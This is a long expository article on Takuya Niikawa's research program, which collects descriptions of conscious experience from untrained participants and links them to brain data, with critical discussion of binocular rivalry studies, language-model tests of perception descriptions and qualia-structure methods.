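# Takuya Niikawa's program of phenomenology-based consciousness science

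## Why consciousness science needs better descriptions of experience

Takuya Niikawa's program of phenomenology-based consciousness science aims to get detailed, reliable descriptions of experience from ordinary experimental participants and use them as scientific data. Niikawa is a philosopher at Kobe University who has also written about perception, the aesthetics of consciousness and the ethics of research on lab-grown brain tissue. His main collaborators are the philosopher Katsunori Miyahara, of Hokkaido University, and two neuroscientists, Hiro Taiyo Hamada and Satoshi Nishida. The four began in 2016 with a two-year grant on the methods of consciousness research, according to Japan's National Institute of Informatics. They published two papers on method in 2020. Since 2024, Nishida has led a larger project that turns verbal descriptions into numbers and compares them with brain activity,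 and Niikawa leads its phenomenology group.

The program addresses a mismatch between experience and the way experiments record it. In a standard experiment on consciousness, the participant presses a button, says yes or no, or picks a number on a scale. Niikawa, Miyahara and colleagues (2020), in *A new experimental phenomenological method to explore the subjective features*, grant that such reports work very well for features that can be isolated from the rest of the experience, such as whether one sees a house or a face, whether something on a screen has changed, or how loud a tone is. The reports work poorly for more elusive features, above all how an experience fits together in space and unfolds in time. In the *Area Overview*, a statement of the 2024 project's aims from NICT, the institute where Nishida works, the group gives this limitation as the main reason so little research has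 looked for the neural mechanisms behind such features.

An independent study has since shown how much key presses can leave out about binocular rivalry, the alternation between two images that people experience when each eye sees a different one. Participants usually press one key for each image, and researchers tend to treat the transition between images as a single kind of event. In *The complexity of human subjective experience during binocular rivalry*, Yilmaz, Pabel and colleagues (2025) asked participants to describe these transitions in words and drawings. The descriptions from the 41 people in the final analysis fell into 20 categories. On average, a participant reported two or three categories for each pair of images. Each participant's answers were consistent across two sessions about a month apart, but participants differed from one another. The raters who sorted the descriptions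 agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.51, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the evidence for variety is stronger than the evidence for exactly 20 categories. Participants pressed no key during a transition, so all transitions look alike in the key-press record. A brain-imaging study that relies on such a record may therefore average over quite different experiences.

### The felt side of experience

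These researchers want to describe phenomenal consciousness, which is what it is like for someone to see, hurt or feel sad. The term is hard to define more strictly. In *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that the concept is too basic to break into components, and that researchers disagree too widely about what consciousness does to define it by its function, so he defines it by example. Niikawa (2020), in *A Map of Consciousness Studies*, sees neutrality between theories as the advantage of this strategy. Its weakness is that too narrow a choice of examples excludes borderline cases, such as dreamless sleep and vegetative states, before anyone has studied them.

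Illusionists deny that phenomenal consciousness exists. In *Illusionism and definitions of phenomenal consciousness*, Niikawa (2021) examines six ways of characterising the term and finds no single sense in which illusionists and their opponents disagree about whether one can reasonably doubt that it exists. He concludes that the dispute is fundamentally terminological, since illusionists use the term in a sense that leaves room for doubt and their opponents use it in a sense that leaves none. *Illusionism and a posteriori physicalism* reaches a similar conclusion about the dispute between illusionists and physicalists who accept that conscious states exist. But in *Defining consciousness and denying its existence. Sailing between Charybdis and Scylla* (2025), François Kammerer argues that illusionism remains tenable even when its opponents define the term with as few contentious assumptions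 as they can. If he is right, the disagreement is more than verbal. Researchers can keep collecting descriptions of experience in either case, because illusionists also have to explain why people describe their experiences as they do.

The program takes its method of describing experience from phenomenology, the philosophical tradition that Edmund Husserl founded at the beginning of the 20th century and that Martin Heidegger, Jean-Paul Sartre and Maurice Merleau-Ponty developed. Phenomenologists describe experience as the subject lives it, and they set aside, or "bracket", assumptions about its causes and its metaphysical nature. They begin by suspending what Husserl called the natural attitude, in which people take for granted that things exist by themselves, prior to anyone's experience of them, and attend to those things. Phenomenologists temporarily stop relying on this assumption, without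 doubting that the things are there, and turn their attention to the experience.

In *Developing a Short-term Phenomenological Training Program*, Miyahara, Niikawa and colleagues (2020) use a round plate to explain which features of experience people can describe. As you walk around the plate, it stays round, but how it looks to you keeps changing. How an object appears in experience is a noematic feature. How the subject is aware of the object, for example attentively or vaguely, is a noetic feature. One noetic feature stays constant as you walk, since you keep perceiving the same plate by sight, and another varies, since you see it more clearly from some positions than from others. Someone who says only that the plate is round and white has described neither kind of feature. Miyahara and colleagues add correlative features, which concern how noetic and noematic features affect each other,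 as when a shift of gaze changes how a thing looks.

### How reports go wrong

A person who tries to describe an experience can easily describe something else instead. Miyahara and colleagues write that some participants do not understand what the experimenter wants from them. Drawing on the work of Claire Petitmengin, who is known for her interviews about experience, they also list errors that participants may make even when they understand the task. Participants may not hold their attention on the experience long enough to describe it carefully. They may list objective features of the thing in front of them. Or they may repeat what they already believe about minds. For example, someone who has read that vision is sharp only at the centre may report a blurred periphery without having checked.

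Miyahara and colleagues also cite a well-known 1977 paper in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson concluded that people's verbal reports on their own mental processes are highly unreliable. Nisbett and Wilson were mainly concerned with what people say about the causes of their judgments and choices, so their conclusion applies less to descriptions of experience than to explanations. A shopper can be wrong about why she chose one pair of stockings and still be right about how it looked to her. Participants tend to mix speculative explanations into their descriptions, and Miyahara and colleagues label these separately in their own analyses so that they do not count as descriptions of the experience.

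Practice could remedy some of these failures, but not every limit of introspection. In his map of the field, Niikawa gives the example of a fifteen-year-old Springbank whisky, whose sweetness, smokiness and saltiness people can identify by introspection. Most people lack the skill to describe how the flavours interact with shifts of attention, though training might help. Skill does not help, however, when nobody has worked out what introspection should reveal. For example, philosophers dispute whether people can see one event cause another or only see one event follow another, and it is unclear how the two hypotheses differ in what they predict a person would find through introspection.

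Researchers also cannot have every kind of experience themselves. Those without synaesthesia or schizophrenia have to rely on other people's reports of them, and even a sincere report can be hard to interpret. Niikawa quotes a patient with depersonalization syndrome who felt like an "empty, lifeless shell", standing apart from the rest of the world. It is difficult to understand from this description what the experience is like, although the words are clear.

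Despite these faults, Niikawa does not think science can do without reports. The summary of his part of the 2024 project, in KAKEN's *ナラティブ意識学の創成* (roughly, "creating narrative consciousness studies"), starts from the premise that one can determine what an experience is like only through the subject's introspection and report. His map allows an observer to infer from a groan that someone is in pain, but a groan reveals much less about how the pain changes from moment to moment or affects the person's attention to everything else.

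### Four ways of collecting descriptions

The main precedent for the program is neurophenomenology, which the neuroscientist Francisco Varela proposed in 1996. He thought that descriptions of experience and measurements of the brain should constrain each other. Researchers can use a difference that participants describe to guide their analysis of the brain data, and a pattern in the brain data can prompt them to ask participants about a difference that nobody had mentioned. Researchers have applied the approach to the states that precede epileptic seizures and to the rubber hand illusion, in which people feel that an artificial hand belongs to them.

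Such studies are only as good as the descriptions they use. Miyahara and colleagues distinguish four methods of obtaining descriptions. Two involve training the participants and differ in how long the training lasts. The other two involve no training, and the experimenter either talks with the participants or gives them a fixed set of questions.

Varela's original paper called for long training. He thought that only sustained practice enables participants to suspend the natural attitude, then become familiar with experience as a field of study, and finally put it into words. Researchers who follow him often work with experienced meditators. The training often takes years, which leaves experimenters with a small and unusual group of people to study. Meditators may also bring the teachings of their tradition, which makes it harder to rule out that they are reporting beliefs about the mind rather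 than their experience.

Short training fits into a single visit to the laboratory, and experimenters who use it don't have to find experts. Varela used this method too. In an experiment he published with Antoine Lutz and others in 2002, people with no background in phenomenology learned to report on varying noetic features of their experience. But the published accounts of the training are too sketchy for others to repeat it, and Miyahara and colleagues suspect that this is why few have tried. A more recent protocol from Lutz and his collaborators takes two days, needs qualified instructors and deals only with meditation. Miyahara and colleagues saw short training as neglected and designed their own program, which they tested on untrained participants with mixed results.

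In the interview method, the experimenter guides the description so that the participant can concentrate on giving it. Interviewing well takes considerable training, but Miyahara and colleagues judge that interviews are still more popular in recent work than either training method.

Any psychologist can administer a questionnaire, and the standardised answers are easy to analyse. Researchers have used questionnaires mostly to study altered states, such as psychedelic experience, sleep paralysis and the hallucinations of people with Parkinson's disease. The hard part is writing the questions, because the researcher already needs good descriptions of the experience to know what to ask. Miyahara and colleagues argue that these descriptions have to come from the other three methods. A questionnaire can show how common a feature is, but it is poorly suited to finding features its designer did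 not think of.

The four methods can be combined. For example, the contrast-based method that Niikawa and colleagues published in 2020 uses both an interview and a questionnaire in the same experiment. It also relies on three techniques. One is front-loading phenomenology, which means using phenomenological reflection to form the hypotheses that an experiment then tests. These hypotheses can come from the writings of classical phenomenologists or from the experimenters' own reflection on the experience they are studying.

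In a second-person interview, an interviewer helps the participant describe an experience without suggesting what the description should say. The interviewer uses what Petitmengin calls "content-empty" questions, which only seek clarification of words the participant has already used. If a participant says that a figure looked shaky, the interviewer asks what she means by shaky. Asking whether the figure moved from left to right would introduce an idea she hadn't mentioned. This restriction matters even more after front-loading, because experimenters who already have hypotheses know which answers they hope to hear.

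Phenomenal contrast brings out a feature of one experience by comparing it with a similar experience that lacks the feature. Niikawa and colleagues illustrate it with the taste of Vegemite, a salty yeast spread. A person who struggles to describe the taste will find more to say after comparing it with miso, and something different after comparing it with Japanese salted fish guts. What the participant notices therefore depends on the comparison the experimenter chooses. Niikawa and colleagues accept this but deny that it makes a description false. It does make the description selective, because a feature that both experiences share may go unmentioned.

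### Which questions descriptions can help answer

Niikawa's map divides questions about consciousness into five kinds. Definitional questions are about what the word "consciousness" means, and phenomenological questions are about what features consciousness has. Epistemological questions concern how we know about our own consciousness and that of others. Ontological questions concern how consciousness fits into the physical world. Axiological questions concern its value, whether cognitive, epistemic, moral or aesthetic.

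Descriptions from participants bear most directly on the phenomenological questions, which Niikawa divides into questions about content, dimension and structure. Content is what varies from one experience to the next, such as colours, tastes and shapes. Dimension is the kind of experience, such as perceptual, emotional or cognitive. Structure is the features that stay the same, such as the unity of experience. Descriptions of structure are needed most, because whole theories can depend on claims about it. Integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a certain kind of integrated information in a physical system, starts from five "axioms" about the essential properties of experience, which its advocates consider immediately evident. Niikawa replies that several philosophers doubt these axioms, so the advocates need to justify them, if necessary by means other than introspection.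 Careful descriptions from many people could supply some of the missing evidence, but they could hardly prove that every possible experience has a given feature.

Training programs and interview techniques fall under the epistemological questions. Niikawa places them in what he calls the betterment approach, which looks for ways to know consciousness better, beyond explaining how we know it now. Descriptions help less with axiological questions. On reflection, people tend to think that they could not tell objects apart without visual experience, yet patients with blindsight succeed at such tasks while feeling that they are guessing. Even this counterexample depends on the patients' reports that they saw nothing.

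The ontological question about mind and brain depends on descriptions of experience at an early stage, because neuroscientists can only find brain activity that correlates with a feature of experience if someone has identified that feature. Better descriptions would give neuroscientists more features to study, but would not explain the correlations. Niikawa points out that the same correlation is compatible with brain activity causing the experience, grounding it or being identical to it. The other ontological question is which things in the world are conscious. On Niikawa's account, researchers approach it either by intuition or by reasoning from a theory, so human descriptions of experience can affect the answer only through the theories they support or undermine.

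## Two ways of getting reliable descriptions from untrained people

Neuroscientists who want to study more features of experience need people who can describe those features, and Niikawa's group wanted those people to be ordinary volunteers. Niikawa's final report on the 2016 grant, *Philosophical Investigation of the methodological basis of scientific consciousness studies*, describes two methods the group developed for this purpose, a short training program and an interview.

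### Training in a single visit

Miyahara and colleagues wanted a method that requires little preparation by either the experimenter or the participant. Their program has two stages. In illusion training, participants hear a short explanation of the difference between an object and how they experience it, and then describe what it is like to look at ambiguous figures. The figures are the Necker cube, a line drawing that people see as a cube facing first one way and then another, and a drawing that looks like either a witch or a man. The lines on the paper stay the same while their appearance changes, which makes the appearance easier to notice. A good description of the Necker cube would mention that its appearance switches, that viewers can cause the switch by imagining they are looking from a different position, and that neither appearance is easy to hold.

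In guidance training, the trainer points out which parts of the participant's description concern the experience and which concern only the object, then asks about what is missing. For example, the trainer might ask "How many cubes did you see?" if the participant never mentioned the switch, or, if she did, ask what she does when she tries to see the cube as a flat pattern. The participant then describes the figure again, and the trainer comments again. Such questions can suggest ideas to the participant, but they concern only the training figures, and the tests used other things.

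In the first experiment, ten people went through both stages. Three controls described similar figures that do not switch, and the trainers then just went over these descriptions with them. Everyone described the experience of seeing a drawing of a smiling face and two objects, a branch and a glass, before, between and after the two stages. Eight of the ten trained participants improved in some way. Five improved with both the drawing and the objects, two with the drawing only, and one only in the test between the stages. None of the controls improved.

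One participant first said that the branch had different colours, as if it had a front and a back, and that it thinned into a Y-shape, then wondered whether people ever look carefully at branches in the street. After both stages, the same participant reported that the thin end "looks like stretching toward me" when they focused on it, and that this impression weakened when they shifted their gaze to the thick end. The participant had moved from describing the branch and branches in general to describing how the branch looked at that moment and how its look depended on the way they were looking.

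Three controls are very few, but if the training had made no difference, there would be only about a 3.5% chance that all three would be among the five people who did not improve. The grading is a bigger worry, because Miyahara and colleagues judged improvement by comparing descriptions and mention no step that kept the graders from knowing which ones came after the training.

Guidance training was hard to give because the trainer has to respond on the spot to whatever the participant says. Seven of the ten participants had already improved somewhat after illusion training, so Miyahara and colleagues tried that stage alone on 18 new people, with no control group. Only five improved. Two others had described their experience fairly well from the start. Seven paid little attention to their experience before or after the training, and four did not even keep to what they were looking at. One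 of these four looked at a circle with a wavy line through it and talked about soft-boiled eggs, then after the training talked about takoyaki, a ball-shaped snack, and about having always lived in Osaka.

Miyahara and colleagues could not explain why the effect was smaller. Harder tests were probably not the reason, since the second experiment used only pictures, which had been easier than objects in the first experiment. The groups were too small for a firm comparison.

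Miyahara and colleagues draw three lessons. First, people differ in their aptitude for describing experience, and researchers should find out what this aptitude consists of. Miyahara and colleagues suspect that it overlaps with the skills of attention that help people draw from observation. Second, the skill transfers poorly. One participant learned to describe how the smiling face changed with the focus of attention, but still speculated about what the glass was for and how it had been made. Third, a training program should intervene more actively than illusion training but demand less of the experimenter than guidance training. They suggest a filmed demonstration in which an experienced phenomenologist describes a figure, along with explicit warnings about common errors. They see little hope of writing a manual for giving feedback, because its writer would first have to study many sessions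 run without one.

In *Capturing Inner Experience At Scale*, Carmon, Bersch and colleagues (2026) attempted something close to such a manual, for interviews instead of training. They worked with the psychologist Russell Hurlburt to build an AI interviewer for his method, in which a beeper sounds at random moments of the day and an interviewer later helps the person describe what was in their experience at that instant. Trained interviewers are so scarce that studies rarely have more than ten participants. The team first told a language model to imitate Hurlburt's transcripts, but it drifted away from the moment of the beep, accepted vague answers and was sycophantic. They then wrote out the judgments an interviewer has to make. Before asking its next question, the model now rates each answer on up to eleven points, such as whether the person is describing the exact moment or a longer stretch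 of time. The team has not yet formally compared the model's interviews with those of experts, so it is not yet known whether the written rules can replace an interviewer's skill.

### Comparing rivalry with an imitation

In *Methodological lessons in neurophenomenology* (2013), Bockelman, Reinerman-Jones and Gallagher argued that the interviewer should be trained, not the participant. The contrast-based method takes this approach. Niikawa and colleagues tried it on binocular rivalry in four steps: they formed hypotheses, interviewed participants, gave a questionnaire and tested the hypotheses against both sets of answers.

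They formed eight hypotheses, mainly by looking at rivalry themselves, and made an animation that imitates it. In real rivalry, each eye saw a patch of black and white stripes, tilted in opposite directions for the two eyes. In the imitation, both eyes saw the same animation, which moved at random among the two patches and six mixtures of them. They set the timing with a computational model of rivalry. The imitation had to be close, because if it had changed at a constant speed, participants would have said that rivalry is irregular, which anyone can notice without a comparison, and might have looked no further.

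Twenty people aged 20 to 28 took part, none of whom had majored in philosophy or psychology. They first had to tell the two displays apart, having been told only that an image on the screen was really changing in some cases and merely appeared to change in others. Nine participants gave consistent answers by the end of the first ten trials, and they were right 88% of the time. The others needed more trials. This task made participants concentrate on the difference between the displays, and it confirmed that the imitation was good enough to cause mistakes. It also identified two people who could not tell the displays apart correctly, whom the experimenters excluded from the analysis.

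During the interview, participants could ask to see either display at any time, so they did not have to describe it from memory. They explained how they told the two apart, and the interviewer asked them to clarify their own words. The interviewer then asked how the figures looked, how the participants were looking at them, and how the participants felt. After the interview, with the displays gone, participants filled in a 25-item questionnaire. Three items were about how hard it was to tell the displays apart. The other 22 were statements related to the hypotheses, which participants rated for each display from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree).

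A hypothesis passed the interview test if more than six of the 18 remaining participants said something that supported it and none contradicted it. It passed the questionnaire test if the average ratings for rivalry and for the imitation differed significantly. Four hypotheses passed both tests, one passed only the questionnaire test, and three passed neither.

| Hypothesis about rivalry | Participants for / against in the interview | Significant difference in the questionnaire |
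|---|---|---|
| Changes have no clear start or end in time (temporal indeterminacy) | 8 / 0 | Yes |
| Changes have no clear location or boundary (diachronic spatial indeterminacy) | 9 / 0 | Yes |
| The two images do not always seem to lie on one plane (spatial disunity) | 8 / 0 | Yes |
| Changes depend on the viewer's attention, blinks and so on (sensitivity to subject's change) | 12 / 0 | Yes |
| The image keeps making small, irregular changes (instability) | 7 / 2 | Yes |
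| The image looks indistinct even at a single moment (synchronic spatial indeterminacy) | 9 / 2 | No |
| It is hard to keep one's gaze on the central dot (difficulty of fixation) | 7 / 1 | No |
| The distance to the image is unclear (ambiguous depth) | 0 / 0 | No |

Temporal indeterminacy is one of the successes. One participant could not catch the moment of change in rivalry and said, "I find myself already seeing something different." In the questionnaire, participants tended to agree that it was unclear when the changes in rivalry started and ended (a mean of 1.61) and to disagree with the same statement about the imitation (−1.1). Earlier researchers had described the transition as wave-like. The new finding is that, at least with these striped patches, people often cannot say when the wave begins or ends.

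Niikawa and colleagues found no evidence for or against ambiguous depth in the interviews. They call this puzzling because participants did report seeing one set of stripes in front of the other, which the researchers expected to make the distance unclear. They ask whether people need some expertise to notice the ambiguity. But there may be no puzzle, since a person can see two layers and still have a definite impression of how far away each one is. The questionnaire result is also weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it may seem. Mean ratings on all four distance items differed in the predicted direction, and with only 18 people, a real but modest difference could easily miss significance.

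### Weak points of the method

The four researchers who formed the hypotheses also coded the interviews. Each marked the relevant passages in five participants' descriptions, and all four then decided together which hypotheses each passage supported or contradicted. They had listed in advance what would count for and against each hypothesis, and they looked for both. But they report no measure of their agreement before the discussion, and some decisions could have gone the other way. One participant said that the diagonals in rivalry took turns "coming in front of and going behind" each other. Niikawa and colleagues counted this as support for spatial disunity but not for ambiguous depth, although their list for ambiguous depth included descriptions in which the distance to the figure is not always constant.

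Niikawa and colleagues admit that they chose the threshold for the interview test arbitrarily, as no standard exists, but they consider it conservative. It is strict about contrary descriptions, since a single one is enough to reject a hypothesis. It is lenient when participants say nothing relevant; the hypothesis about temporal indeterminacy passed even though this was true of ten of the 18 participants. Had the test required support from more than half of the participants, only the hypothesis about attention and blinks would have passed, and previous research had already established that one. Niikawa and colleagues treat this agreement with earlier findings as strong evidence that the method is valid. It is somewhat reassuring that the method can recover a known feature, but they knew of this feature when they wrote the hypothesis.

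A different problem with the questionnaire is that participants answered it from memory. Niikawa and colleagues do not specifically defend this, but the interview partly makes up for it because it took place during viewing. Averaging the questionnaire items can also hide conflicting results among them. For example, instability passed the questionnaire test even though participants rated the imitation higher than real rivalry on the statement that the figure changed in an unexpected way.

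Researchers can study the timing of an experience without relying on memory. In *INs and OUTs of faces in consciousness*, Quettier, Di Lello and colleagues (2023) had 40 students move a joystick to track rivalry between two faces as they experienced it. The students moved it more slowly when a face was coming into view than when it was fading. But the joystick traces a start and an end even for someone who was unsure of both, so researchers still need verbal descriptions to learn whether a change felt indeterminate.

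Expectation could also have shaped the descriptions. Lush, Botan and colleagues (2020), in *Trait phenomenological control predicts experience of mirror synaesthesia*, studied people's ability to change their own experience, without noticing, to fit what a task seems to require. Among 353 people, those who responded more strongly to hypnotic suggestion also reported a stronger rubber hand illusion, although this trait accounted for only about 9% of the variation in reports. The trait predicted reports about equally well in the usual control condition, so a control condition does not by itself remove the influence of expectation. The evidence is correlational because the researchers' attempt to change participants' expectations failed. Ehrsson and colleagues dispute the connection, and Lush and colleagues defend it in *Reply to: No specific relationship between hypnotic suggestibility and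 the rubber hand illusion* (2022).

Niikawa and colleagues knew of this work and did not explain rivalry to their participants, to limit the effect of expectation. But their instructions may still have given a hint. Someone who hears that one kind of change is a "mere appearance" might expect it to look vaguer or to depend more on the viewer, and several of the successful hypotheses were that it would differ in these ways. One participant said that rivalry gave the impression that the image "hasn't really changed", and Niikawa and colleagues attribute this remark to the wording of the instructions. Expectation cannot account for everything, since participants had to tell the displays apart before they could apply different expectations to them. Researchers could check how much expectation matters by testing whether people who score higher on the scale from *The Japanese version of the Phenomenological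 Control Scale* (2025) also report more of the predicted features.

The results also depend on the imitation. Niikawa and colleagues acknowledge that a different one, such as a replay based on each participant's own key presses, might have drawn attention to other features. They respond with their Vegemite analogy: if Marmite tasted exactly like Vegemite, comparing the two would teach a taster nothing, but what she had learned by comparing Vegemite with miso would still hold. Similarly, a perfect imitation of rivalry would yield no descriptions, but that possibility does not invalidate the descriptions people gave with the help of an imperfect one.

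The analogy helps less with judgments of degree. A food that tastes salty next to bread may taste mild next to miso. Similarly, the changes in rivalry may have seemed unclear partly because the changes in the animation were unusually clear. Repeating the experiment with other imitations, which Niikawa and colleagues also recommend, would test this.

### How the findings compare with a later study

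Yilmaz and colleagues sorted descriptions of rivalry transitions into 20 categories, but they elicited the descriptions without such a comparison. They also varied what people saw, using gratings (striped patterns), pictures of a face and a house, moving dots, and combinations of these. Their results support spatial disunity, since more than half of the participants reported transitions in which one image lay over the other.

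Their results also limit how far the two hypotheses about indeterminate changes can apply. More than half of the participants reported immediate switches, which were most common with moving dots. Gradual waves were most common with two gratings or with a grating and a picture. Niikawa and colleagues used only striped patches and had warned that their findings might not hold for other images. Some participants in the later study also drew transitions with a definite layout, such as half of one image beside half of the other. Immediate switches are harder to interpret, because they may have a clear moment of change or may be what the earlier participant meant by finding herself already seeing something different.

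The two studies have different limitations. Niikawa and colleagues used the interviews only to test their eight hypotheses, and they deliberately skipped the last stage of their coding procedure, in which the analyst builds a general account of the experience. Their results therefore could not include a feature that none of the hypotheses covered. Yilmaz and colleagues started with four categories from a pilot study and added new ones whenever a description did not fit. The rater who tested their scheme had a vision deficit and could not experience rivalry, so he could not read his own experience of it into the descriptions. However, their participants had to recall dozens of transitions after four minutes of viewing, and the last few may have dominated their answers, whereas participants in the contrast-based experiment could look again while they spoke.

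Niikawa and colleagues suggested that three of their hypotheses got mixed responses because people experience rivalry differently. They held only one session per person, so they could not rule out that each person's answers varied from one occasion to the next. Yilmaz and colleagues held two sessions and found that people's categories matched their own earlier ones more closely than they matched other people's (0.87 against 0.82, where 1 means identical), a small but statistically reliable difference. This shows that the differences between people are partly stable, but Yilmaz and colleagues point out that people may differ in how they describe an experience as well as in the experience itself. Someone who calls every fast change "immediate" will give consistent answers a month apart, even if another person who sees the same thing would call it a wave.

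## From descriptions to measured structure

Two people can describe the same experience in different words, so researchers need a common measure to compare many descriptions. Nishida's project, Narrative Consciousness Studies, attempts to build one. In this project, a narrative is a detailed verbal description of an experience. The project runs from April 2024 to the end of March 2027, according to KAKEN.

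Niikawa's group develops interviews and training to collect narratives from people without special knowledge. A group led by Hitomi Yanaka, a computer scientist at the University of Tokyo, then uses AI-based text analysis to turn the meaning of the narratives into numbers. Finally, Nishida's group looks for brain activity that varies with those numbers.

Suppose participants describe several transitions in binocular rivalry. A language model could score each description for how indefinite the change seemed. It could also turn each description into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Researchers could then test whether activity in some part of the brain rises and falls with the score. Since people describe an experience after having it, they would also have to decide which seconds of brain activity correspond to each description.

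Much of this is still a plan. In *Narrative Consciousness Studies*, an outline from Japan's education ministry (MEXT), the groups promise a large public dataset of narratives labelled by meaning, an analysis system in which people work alongside software, and a technique for reading complex properties of experience from brain activity. CiNet, the brain research centre where Nishida works, lists a 2026 book chapter by him on combining narratives with brain measurements, but no research paper yet that takes narratives through all three steps. The published studies cover separate parts of the sequence.

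### Can language models interpret descriptions of experience?

Tomoki Doi, Yanaka, Niikawa and others made a first attempt at the text analysis before the project began. In September 2023 they gave a talk on analysing narratives of experience by their deeper features as well as their surface wording. Later work has addressed the labels such analysis needs. NICT's *Publications* includes a 2026 guideline, co-written by Niikawa, for dividing spoken Japanese narratives into parts using the linguist William Labov's scheme. In *Conscious Experience Ontology*, Watahiki and Yanaka draw on an interview method called microphenomenology to propose a shared set of categories for consciousness research.

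Two papers from 2025 tested whether AI models that take both pictures and text can interpret statements about how things look. *Bridging Perception and Language*, by Watahiki, Doi and colleagues including Niikawa and Miyahara (2025), studied amodal completion, in which people perceive a whole object although part of it is hidden. The test has 122 questions, each with a picture and two descriptions. For a picture of a glass with a straw, the correct description is that the glass seems to have a back shaped like its front. In one version of the question, the wrong description is that the hidden end of the straw seems to be shaped like a spoon. In the other, it is that the straw doesn't seem to continue into the glass.

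The researchers collected 101 responses online and dropped any question that fewer than half of the respondents got right. On the remaining questions, people averaged 94%. In Japanese, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 93%, GPT-4o 89%, and three versions of an open model, LLaVA-NeXT, between 56% and 67%. But when the researchers replaced every picture with a blank image, Claude still scored 91%. It could answer most of the questions from the wording alone, so its high score is poor evidence that it can relate a description to what a person saw.

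In some cases, a model did better with the blank image than with the picture. Watahiki and colleagues suspect that the models misread the Japanese verb *mieru*, which literally means "can be seen" but in one common construction means "looks as if". Under the literal reading, saying that an invisible back "can be seen" is contradictory. The explanation is plausible, but these cases hardly support it, because the difference in each is only one or two questions. For example, Claude's accuracy on hidden colours was 83% with the pictures and 89% without them, a difference of two questions out of 36. The largest LLaVA model's scores, 60% in Japanese and 90% in English, are stronger evidence of some difficulty with Japanese, but they don't show that the verb is the cause.

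In *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025) asked models about both a figure's actual features and how they appear. Niikawa was not an author, but his group teaches the same distinction in its training program. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, for example, two circles of the same size appear to differ in size because of the circles around them. GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 75% of the genuine illusions. The most common answers among 52 human participants were both correct for 62.5%, since people often misjudged the figures' actual features.

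The researchers also made fake illusions, in which the circle that looks bigger really is bigger. They gave GPT-4o the fake versions of the 21 genuine illusions it had got entirely right, and it answered both questions correctly for only three. Claude 3.5 got none of its 17 right, while the human answers were all correct. The models had apparently recognised a famous illusion and given the textbook answer. A language model that scores narratives could make a similar mistake by assuming that a participant experienced what people usually report. Both papers tested models from 2024, and current models are far more capable, but researchers would still need checks like the fake illusions before trusting such scores.

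### The phenomenological attitude in a brain scanner

The group's main imaging result concerns the phenomenological attitude, the stance people take when they suspend the natural attitude and attend to their experience. In *Neurophenomenology on the Structures of Consciousness* (2021), Niikawa reported that the group had run an experiment on the neural basis of phenomenological reflection and was analysing the data. The group presented its findings at conferences in 2023 and posted a preprint in July 2024.

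*Neural correlates of phenomenological attitude toward perceptual experience* describes an experiment by Nishida, Hamada and colleagues in which participants chose which of two sentences better captured their experience of what they had just been shown. The researchers wrote some pairs to induce the natural attitude and others to induce the phenomenological attitude. Participants made fewer errors in the phenomenological condition but took longer to answer. The researchers could use patterns of brain activity, measured by functional MRI, to tell which condition a participant was in. The informative areas were the premotor cortex, the posterior parietal cortex, the supplementary motor area and the cerebellum, most of which help to plan or control movement. Activity there was weaker in the phenomenological condition, and the researchers conclude that this attitude depends on suppressing information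 related to action.

They also take slower answers with fewer errors as a sign that the conditions differ in more than difficulty. But people who answer more slowly often make fewer errors because they are being careful. The two conditions also used different sentences, so the brain patterns could partly reflect what participants were reading. Slower preparation of the response could also explain a difference in motor areas. To link the patterns to the attitude itself, researchers would need to induce both attitudes with closely matched sentences and response times.

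The researchers decided beforehand which sentence was correct, so a low error rate means that participants agreed with the description the researchers expected. Deciding this beforehand is reasonable for obvious features of experience, such as a glass seeming to have a back. It would not work for features that vary between people, which are the features researchers most need narratives to study.

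More recent work comes closer to the project's last step. In 2025, Niikawa, Nishida and two colleagues presented posters on using word vectors to decode the content of mental imagery from brain activity. This links brain activity to word meanings, but it would be harder to link it to a participant's account of how an image appeared and changed.

### Comparing experiences without describing them

Another Japanese project asks people to compare experiences instead of describing them, which avoids most of the difficulties of language. Naotsugu Tsuchiya, a neuroscientist at Monash University in Australia, leads the project, which runs from April 2023 to March 2028 according to KAKEN's *Qualia Structure*. It studies the structure of qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as the redness of red. A qualia structure is the pattern of relations among these qualities.

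The two projects share some people. NICT's *Members* lists Tsuchiya and the philosopher Shigeru Taguchi among the narrative project's six advisers. In lecture slides from October, Tsuchiya (2025) lists Taguchi and Yuko Ishihara as the phenomenologists in his own project. Taguchi directs the Hokkaido University centre where Miyahara works. According to NII, Ishihara has worked with Niikawa on one grant, but Niikawa's record includes no publication or grant shared with Tsuchiya. The documented link between the two men is therefore Tsuchiya's role as an adviser.

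In Tsuchiya's method, a participant sees two colours and rates how similar they are. From many such ratings, the researchers make a table with a distance for every pair of colours, where a larger number means that the colours look less alike. They make a second table from other people's ratings and remove the colour names from both. A computer then looks for the matching between the two sets of colours that best preserves the distances. The researchers then restore the names and check whether red matched red.

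A small example shows when this works. Suppose two people both rate the distance between red and orange as 2, between orange and green as 5, and between red and green as 7. There are six ways to match one person's three colours with the other's. Each way pairs one person's three distances with the other's, and the differences within those pairs can be added up. Matching every colour with itself gives a total of 0. Swapping red and green pairs a distance of 2 with one of 5, and a distance of 5 with one of 2, for a total of 6. But if both people had rated the distance between red and orange as 5, orange would be equally far from red and green, and swapping those two would also give a total of 0.

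| Colours matched with the first person's red, orange and green | Total mismatch with distances 2, 5, 7 | Total mismatch with distances 5, 5, 7 |
|---|---|---|
| red, orange, green | 0 | 0 |
| green, orange, red | 6 | 0 |
| orange, red, green | 4 | 4 |
| red, green, orange | 10 | 4 |
| orange, green, red | 10 | 4 |
| green, red, orange | 10 | 4 |

Only the correct matching fits the first set of distances, but with the second set, the ratings cannot be used to tell whether a person sees colours as others do or has red and green swapped. The method can therefore rule out such an inversion only if the structure is asymmetric enough.

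With 93 colours there are far too many matchings to try them all. The researchers use a technique called Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport, which also allows one colour to match several others in part. In its usual form, it looks for the matching Γ that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ (D(i,k) − D′(j,l))² × Γ(i,j) × Γ(k,l)

Here D(i,k) is the distance between colours i and k in the first table, D′(j,l) is the distance between colours j and l in the second, and Γ(i,j) is the extent to which i matches j. The sum runs over all combinations of i, j, k and l. A matching is worse if it pairs two colours that look alike in one table with two that look very different in the other.

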